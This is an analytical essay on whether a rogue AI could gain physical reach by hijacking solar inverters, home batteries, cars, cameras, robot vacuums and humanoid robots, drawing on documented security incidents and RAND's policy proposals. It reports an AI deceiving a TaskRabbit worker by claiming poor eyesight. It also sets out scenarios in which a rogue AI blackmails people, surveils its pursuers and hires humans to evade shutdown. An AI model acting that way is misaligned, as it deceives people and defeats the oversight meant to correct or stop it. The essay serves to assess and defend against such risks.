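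Home solar power shows how much capacity can depend on a few companies. The panels feed an inverter, which converts their output into alternating current for the home and the grid, and most new inverters connect to the maker's servers. Bert Hubert's *The gigantic and unregulated power plants in the cloud* argues that 15,000 MW of solar power in the Netherlands is under remote control through such servers. Operators on the European continent hold fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so switching off a fifth of the Dutch total on a sunny day would use them up. Hubert wants governments to remove this central off switch or regulate the companies as energy suppliers. The Dutch government replied in November 2024 that a problem was very unlikely, without explaining why.

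In March 2025 the security company Forescout published *SUN:DOWN*, which describes 46 new flaws in this equipment, in products from three large makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It also lists 93 flaws that were already public, four-fifths of them serious or critical. Some of the new flaws gave access to the makers' cloud platforms, according to TechRadar. Forescout, which sells security products, warned of blackouts. It found the flaws in products on sale but did not attack a grid. According to Elektor's *Solar Power Inverters*, the makers have since dealt with all 46.

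Manufacturers can also cut off their customers' electricity. In November 2024, some inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries, apparently because Deye had not authorised their sale there. Deye was in a commercial dispute with its American distributor, Sol-Ark. There is no reliable public figure for how many inverters stopped, and the shutdown had no known effect on any grid.

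Batteries give an attacker more power per device than solar panels do, because a battery can switch between charging and discharging. *Resilience at the Edge*, by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, counts 450,000 home batteries and 4.2 million rooftop solar systems in Australia. If a typical battery can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts, reversing it changes the balance of supply and demand by 10 kilowatts. Reversing about 75,000 batteries, a sixth of the total, could then match the sudden loss of Australia's largest generating unit, around 750 MW. The grid is designed to survive that loss, so an attacker would need considerably more batteries. Several companies make them, so compromising one company would reach only some of the total.

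Some countries now require safeguards in the devices themselves. Since 2022, new home car chargers in Britain have had to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or stop charging in response to a signal. If a hundred thousand chargers received the same signal, demand would change gradually enough that reserves could keep up. The delay should frustrate an attacker who sends commands through the maker's servers, unless the attacker can also replace the chargers' software.

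Breaking into a manufacturer is very different from assembling a botnet, because the manufacturer has security staff and can cut off an intruder in one place, which nobody can do for a million separate thermostats. Still, a rogue AI good at hacking might find it easier to gain control of several thousand megawatts of demand through one company's servers than by hacking devices in a million homes.

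### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The blackout is the best recent evidence of how a large modern grid can fail, though no attack caused it. Restoring supplies took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

The cause was excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, lists three major losses of generation (355, 727 and 928 MW) within about 20 seconds in south-western Spain. The voltage was already rising, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose faster after each loss. Small generators, including household solar systems, also disconnected.

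Spain and Portugal had working load shedding, but it couldn't stop the collapse because disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of power and doesn't lower a voltage that is too high. The simulations by Huang and colleagues included protections against abnormal voltage, but their reassuring results depended heavily on load shedding. An attack that mainly disturbed voltage might be harder to contain.

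The three losses came to 2,010 MW, slightly less than the Nordic grid lost in April 2023, when it recovered within minutes. The number of megawatts an attacker controls therefore only roughly predicts the damage, and a grid that is already in trouble might fail after a fairly small disturbance. This doesn't show that household devices could easily have caused the Iberian blackout, because ENTSO-E found many interacting factors, including oscillations, inadequate voltage control and generators that disconnected too readily. The panel also recommends fixes that are possible with existing technology.

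A blackout would shut down the household devices a rogue AI controlled, but most large data centres would switch to backup generators, so the AI's pursuers would keep many of their computers. The AI could still gain from the confusion, or from the threat of another blackout.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

People who have tried to damage energy supplies have targeted industrial equipment. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles such incidents, compares the attacks to arson.

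At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. CERT Polska says the Polish grid would have remained stable even if they had shut down all 30 sites.

At the large heating plant, the attackers had probably been stealing information and passwords for months. They then tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. They got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers stopped a steam turbine there, but the staff reacted quickly and nobody lost heating.

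Much of this professional equipment was no better protected than the cameras that Mirai infected. Many of the controllers still had their factory passwords, and the devices protecting the sites' networks let users log in from the internet with only a password. An AI that can break into household devices by guessing passwords might therefore get into some energy sites the same way.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. Either way, the attackers were experienced and patient, but they failed to interrupt anyone's electricity or heating.

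In December 2015, hackers infected the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers for roughly three hours, as Huang and colleagues recount. The hackers disconnected 30 substations and did not use household appliances.

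## Cameras, locks, vehicles and household robots

Most household devices draw too little electricity to disrupt a grid, but they have other physical capabilities. Cameras and microphones record their surroundings, locks secure or open doors, ovens turn on and off, vacuums and cars move, and a few general-purpose robots can pick things up. The ability to handle objects would help a rogue AI most, but very few household devices have it.

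### Locks and ovens

In August 2017 the company LockState accidentally sent the wrong software update to about 500 smart locks, many of them on Airbnb rentals, which disabled their keypads. Ordinary keys still opened the doors, but repairing or replacing the locks took a week or more. An intruder who controlled the company's servers could have deliberately done the same to every lock of that model.

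Ovens are more worrying because they get hot. In 2019, several owners of the June oven, which people can start from a phone, found that their ovens had heated to about 200°C overnight. The company blamed accidental taps in the app. Ovens are built to withstand that heat, so the danger depends mostly on what someone has left inside.

These devices would add little to an AI's physical reach. Unlocking a door is useful only if someone is waiting outside, and an AI with that person's help can already act in the physical world.

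### Robot vacuums

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum exchanged data with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live video, microphones and floor plans. According to DroneXL (2026), his program collected over 100,000 messages from the devices in nine minutes.

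The fault was in DJI's servers, and Azdoufal had not infected any vacuums. DJI could therefore correct the fault without the owners' help, and it sent out automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the fault itself in late January, that the fault also affected some portable power stations, and that there was no evidence of anyone misusing data. Outsiders can't check the claim about misuse. DJI had also announced that the problem was fixed when thousands of vacuums were still exposed, and DroneXL reports that at least one other flaw remained open on 17 February.

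A hacked robot vacuum can do very little physically. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and, in one home, chased a dog. This frightened the owners, but the vacuums can't climb stairs. Robot lawnmowers are more dangerous because they have blades, though the blades normally stop when the mower is lifted or tipped.

### Cars

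The best-documented remote takeover of a car model is still the Jeep case of 2015. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, spent months finding a way in through the car's radio, which had a mobile internet connection and links to the car's internal networks. This let them reach such cars from anywhere on the mobile carrier's American network. According to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, by the FBI and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, they could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and affect the steering at 5 to 10 miles per hour, and work the door locks, turn signals and radio at any speed.

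Fast driving was less safe than that list suggests. In a demonstration for the magazine *Wired*, Miller and Valasek disabled a Jeep's transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway.

Fiat Chrysler, which made the cars, said the hack had required extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access to a car and a lot of time, PBS reported. That describes the research fairly but is misleading about the risk, because once the two researchers had finished, they could attack other cars remotely, and about 1.4 million had the affected radios.

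The mobile carrier blocked long-range access on 22 July 2015, two days after the regulator received the researchers' report. NHTSA (2015) had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file. Fiat Chrysler still had to recall the cars because attackers nearby could have used other routes, and it posted USB drives with new software to the owners. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler had dealt with 38 per cent of the cars by October 2015, 68 per cent by the following January and almost 99 per cent by July 2017. Carmakers can do this because they can trace the owners, which the seller of an unbranded TV box usually can't do.

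More recent cases have involved the carmakers' servers. In November 2024 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that they could locate, lock, unlock, start and stop any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours (Paganini 2025, *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*). Kowatek's *Millions of Subarus could be remotely unlocked, tracked due to security flaws* notes that a thief would still have had to defeat the immobiliser, which prevents anyone from driving the car away without a key.

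Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that early in 2026 two researchers were similarly able to open and start any of two carmakers' connected cars in several regions of the world. Both companies have since fixed the flaws.

More than a third of the flaws in connected-car software come from outside apps, websites and cloud services, according to *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) warns that the security holes have moved from the cars' own systems to these outside ones. Flaws in the cars themselves can still affect many vehicles. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one that affects Honda, Toyota and Jeep models, but Bluetooth has a short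 range, so an attacker would have to go to each car.

### Robots that can handle objects

The Chinese company Unitree makes a humanoid robot, the G1, that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the G1 and three other Unitree models, one humanoid and two four-legged. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who discovered the flaw, warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby, creating a botnet that spreads by itself. The demonstration they published only restarted the robot. Nine days after they publicly disclosed the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

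*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over a G1 without touching it. An intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, change how it moves and turn off its collision detection. Laflamme showed that one captured robot could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room. The attack relied partly on Unitree's servers, and the company fixed that part within about two months. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software and will take longer to fix.

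Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 robot sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. They call it a Trojan horse for surveillance, but they couldn't confirm that it transmitted sound or video. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, which could profit from alarm about insecure robots.

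According to their paper, the G1 has 8 GB of memory and an RK3588 chip, which some expensive TV boxes also use. A frontier model wouldn't fit on the robot, so a rogue AI would have to either control the robot over a network connection, which people could cut, or leave control to a much smaller model on board.

| Devices | What they can do | How many someone could reach | Route | What limited the harm |
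|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockState locks (2017) | Switch | About 500 | Maker's update, by accident | Ordinary keys still worked |
| DJI Romo vacuums (2026) | Sense and move | Nearly 7,000 | Maker's servers | The finder reported it, and the machines are small and slow |
| Jeeps and other Fiat Chrysler vehicles (2015) | Move | About 1.4 million | Mobile network | The carrier blocked access, and a recall followed |
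| Subaru cars (2024) | Sense and switch | All connected cars in three countries | Maker's servers | Subaru fixed the flaw within a day |
| Unitree robots (2025) | Sense, move and handle objects | Four models, within Bluetooth range | One robot at a time | Short range and few robots |

As with thermostats and inverters, an intruder in a maker's servers can reach a whole product line at once, but the maker can also cut off that access for every device at once. To keep control after that, the intruder would need to have already installed its own software on the devices, which nobody did in these cases. Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them. Subaru fixed its flaw within a day of learning about it, but a rogue AI would not report the flaw and might have months to use it.

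### Keeping an AI's machines running

To keep running for years, a rogue AI would need people or machines to do physical work, because accelerators use a lot of electricity, break down and eventually need replacing.

Meta reported that faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. At that rate, an AI with 100 accelerators would have about nine such faults a year. A restart might clear some, but others would require somebody to open the server and replace a part. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, while a G1 robot can lift only two or three kilograms with one arm and runs for about two hours on a charge.

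The same server draws up to 10 kilowatts, including its fans. A typical home battery of 13.5 kilowatt-hours would run it for about 80 minutes, and a large rooftop solar system could power it around noon on a sunny day. An AI that controlled both could therefore keep the server running for part of the day, but only if somebody had installed the server in that house.

A rogue AI could not use household devices to build new chips. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes around three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into chips. It also depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. To get new accelerators, a rogue AI would have to buy or steal them from the existing chip industry, or gain control of that industry, which employs a great many people.

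A rogue AI could get physical work done much more easily by paying people than by using robots. The price of renting accelerators in the cloud already includes maintenance and electricity. For other jobs, $20,000 would buy either one G1 robot or 800 hours of work at $25 an hour. A hijacked robot would cost less, but it could be used only where its owner keeps it.

People will also do things for strangers they have met only online. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers operated the website for it. In a much more serious case, human recruiters from Russia's Wagner Group enlisted a man through the messaging service Telegram. In March 2024, a group of men he led set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine.

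The police caught those men, and an AI's human helpers might also get caught, change their minds or tell somebody. Robots would be more valuable to the AI if the public knew about it and most people refused to work for it, but owners would also be most likely to switch their robots off in that situation.

### Watching and listening

Household devices are much better at gathering information than at physical work. About 54 million American households had at least one smart home device in 2020, according to the market research firm Parks Associates, cited by Lichtenberg. A rogue AI might use cameras and microphones to find material for blackmail or to watch the people trying to stop it.

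Several companies besides DJI have had security faults in their home cameras or vacuums. The Verge mentions Ecovacs, Narwal, Wyze and Eufy, though vacuums from Samsung and LG did well in a Korean test.

Criminals have taken over home cameras on a large scale. In late 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people accused of hacking more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, many of which had simple passwords. Two of the suspects made about 1,200 videos from intimate footage and sold them for roughly $36,000 in total. This was terrible for the victims, but it amounts to only about one video per hundred cameras and 30 cents of income per camera.

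Human spies and criminals need time to watch footage, a limit that an AI could largely remove. If it took one still picture a minute from a million cameras and ran them through a vision model with 8 billion weights, at 500 tokens per picture, it would process about 720 billion tokens a day. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its maximum speed could process about two billion a day, so the AI would need roughly 330 of them, costing about $20,000 a day at $2.50 an hour each. It could cut the cost a great deal by processing only pictures that showed movement.

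Getting cameras in the right places is harder. The world has more than two billion households, so a million cameras in randomly chosen homes would cover fewer than one in 2,000. If 1,000 people around the world were leading the response to a rogue AI, probably no more than one of them would have one of these cameras at home. A camera that points at the front door or the baby's cot also records very little about its owner's work.

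But a few well-placed cameras can be valuable. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said that Russia had taken over two cameras in Kyiv, one on an apartment balcony, and used them to observe air defences during a missile attack. An AI that knew which building its pursuers worked in might benefit from a single camera across the street.

Access to a maker's servers would help more with finding particular people. In the Subaru case, an intruder could look someone up by surname and postcode, email address, phone number or number plate. Curry writes that this gave a year of the car's locations, accurate to within five metres. Even without video, such a record could show where someone works, sleeps and sees a doctor.

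Much of this information is also for sale. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought personal data on American military personnel from data brokers for as little as 12 cents a person. Brokers also sell location histories collected from phones. They don't sell live video from a living room or recordings of private conversations, so hijacked devices could add those. But an AI able to hack a chosen person's camera could often read that person's email too, and would probably learn more about the response from it.

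### How many robots there are

The market research firm IDC counted about 20.6 million robot vacuums shipped in 2024. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, or one for every 1,600 vacuums shipped the year before. Most of the humanoids went to laboratories, factories and other businesses. Even if they had all gone to homes, fewer than one household in 100,000 worldwide would have received one. A botnet that spread between humanoids by Bluetooth would rarely have a second one within range.

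Tesla, Figure and 1X want to change this by developing humanoid robots for housework. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and planned to have its staff control the robot remotely during chores it hadn't yet learned. This remote control would be attractive to an intruder, because the company would already have built a way to operate the robot's hands from far away.

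Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, thinks today's humanoids will never learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. His main reason is that human hands rely heavily on touch, while developers train robots mostly on video. Lichtenberg wonders whether this would also apply to a robot controlled remotely by a person or an AI agent. It probably would to a large extent, since even a cleverer controller couldn't feel anything through a hand without touch sensors. But a capable AI might partly make up for the missing sense of touch by watching closely and working slowly.

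### RAND's case for acting early

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should prepare before capable robots become common, because millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from carrying out a hostile AI's plans. They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. They consider a hacked Roomba much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid, because an intruder can use only the abilities the maker built in.

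They therefore suggest giving each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power that its job requires. Other proposals include limits on speed and grip, a secure way for authorised people to take control, and software updates only while the robot is plugged into an approved charging station. The update restriction would prevent an intruder from reprogramming robots wirelessly while they are moving around, but it wouldn't help if the intruder had already got into the maker's update system.

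Limiting a robot's on-board computer also has a drawback, because a robot that can't run a large model needs a network connection to do anything difficult, and an intruder could use that connection. The limit probably still helps, because people can cut the connection, whereas a robot with a capable model on board could keep operating without one.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and they see few comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't hurt a country's competitiveness. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines, and malicious builders would ignore the rules. They argue for starting now because companies can still change designs and standards cheaply, which will be much harder once the robots are in use. The paper doesn't estimate how likely a mass takeover is, but the argument holds even if one is unlikely,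 because several of the proposals would also protect people from ordinary hackers and faulty software.

If humanoid sales doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, they would pass a million a year in 2032. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast slower growth, with 1.4 million sold in 2035. Recent progress in AI makes the faster path more plausible than it was when that forecast was made, although better AI doesn't by itself improve the robots' hands or batteries.

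Millions of capable home robots would weaken the main reason to think household devices offer little physical reach. They could carry a server, plug it in and change a failed part, so an AI that controlled enough of them would depend less on people's cooperation. The size of this effect would depend on whether the robots could leave their homes, recharge elsewhere and keep working after their makers had cut them off. Owners would also be close enough to notice if a robot stopped its usual chores to do something else.

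The same models would probably work in warehouses, factories and data centres too, and might depend on the same makers' servers. A few hundred robots that already had access to a data centre would be more useful for maintaining accelerators than a million in private homes. Running a chip factory would still be much harder, because making chips takes specialised equipment and a worldwide supply chain as well as manual labour.
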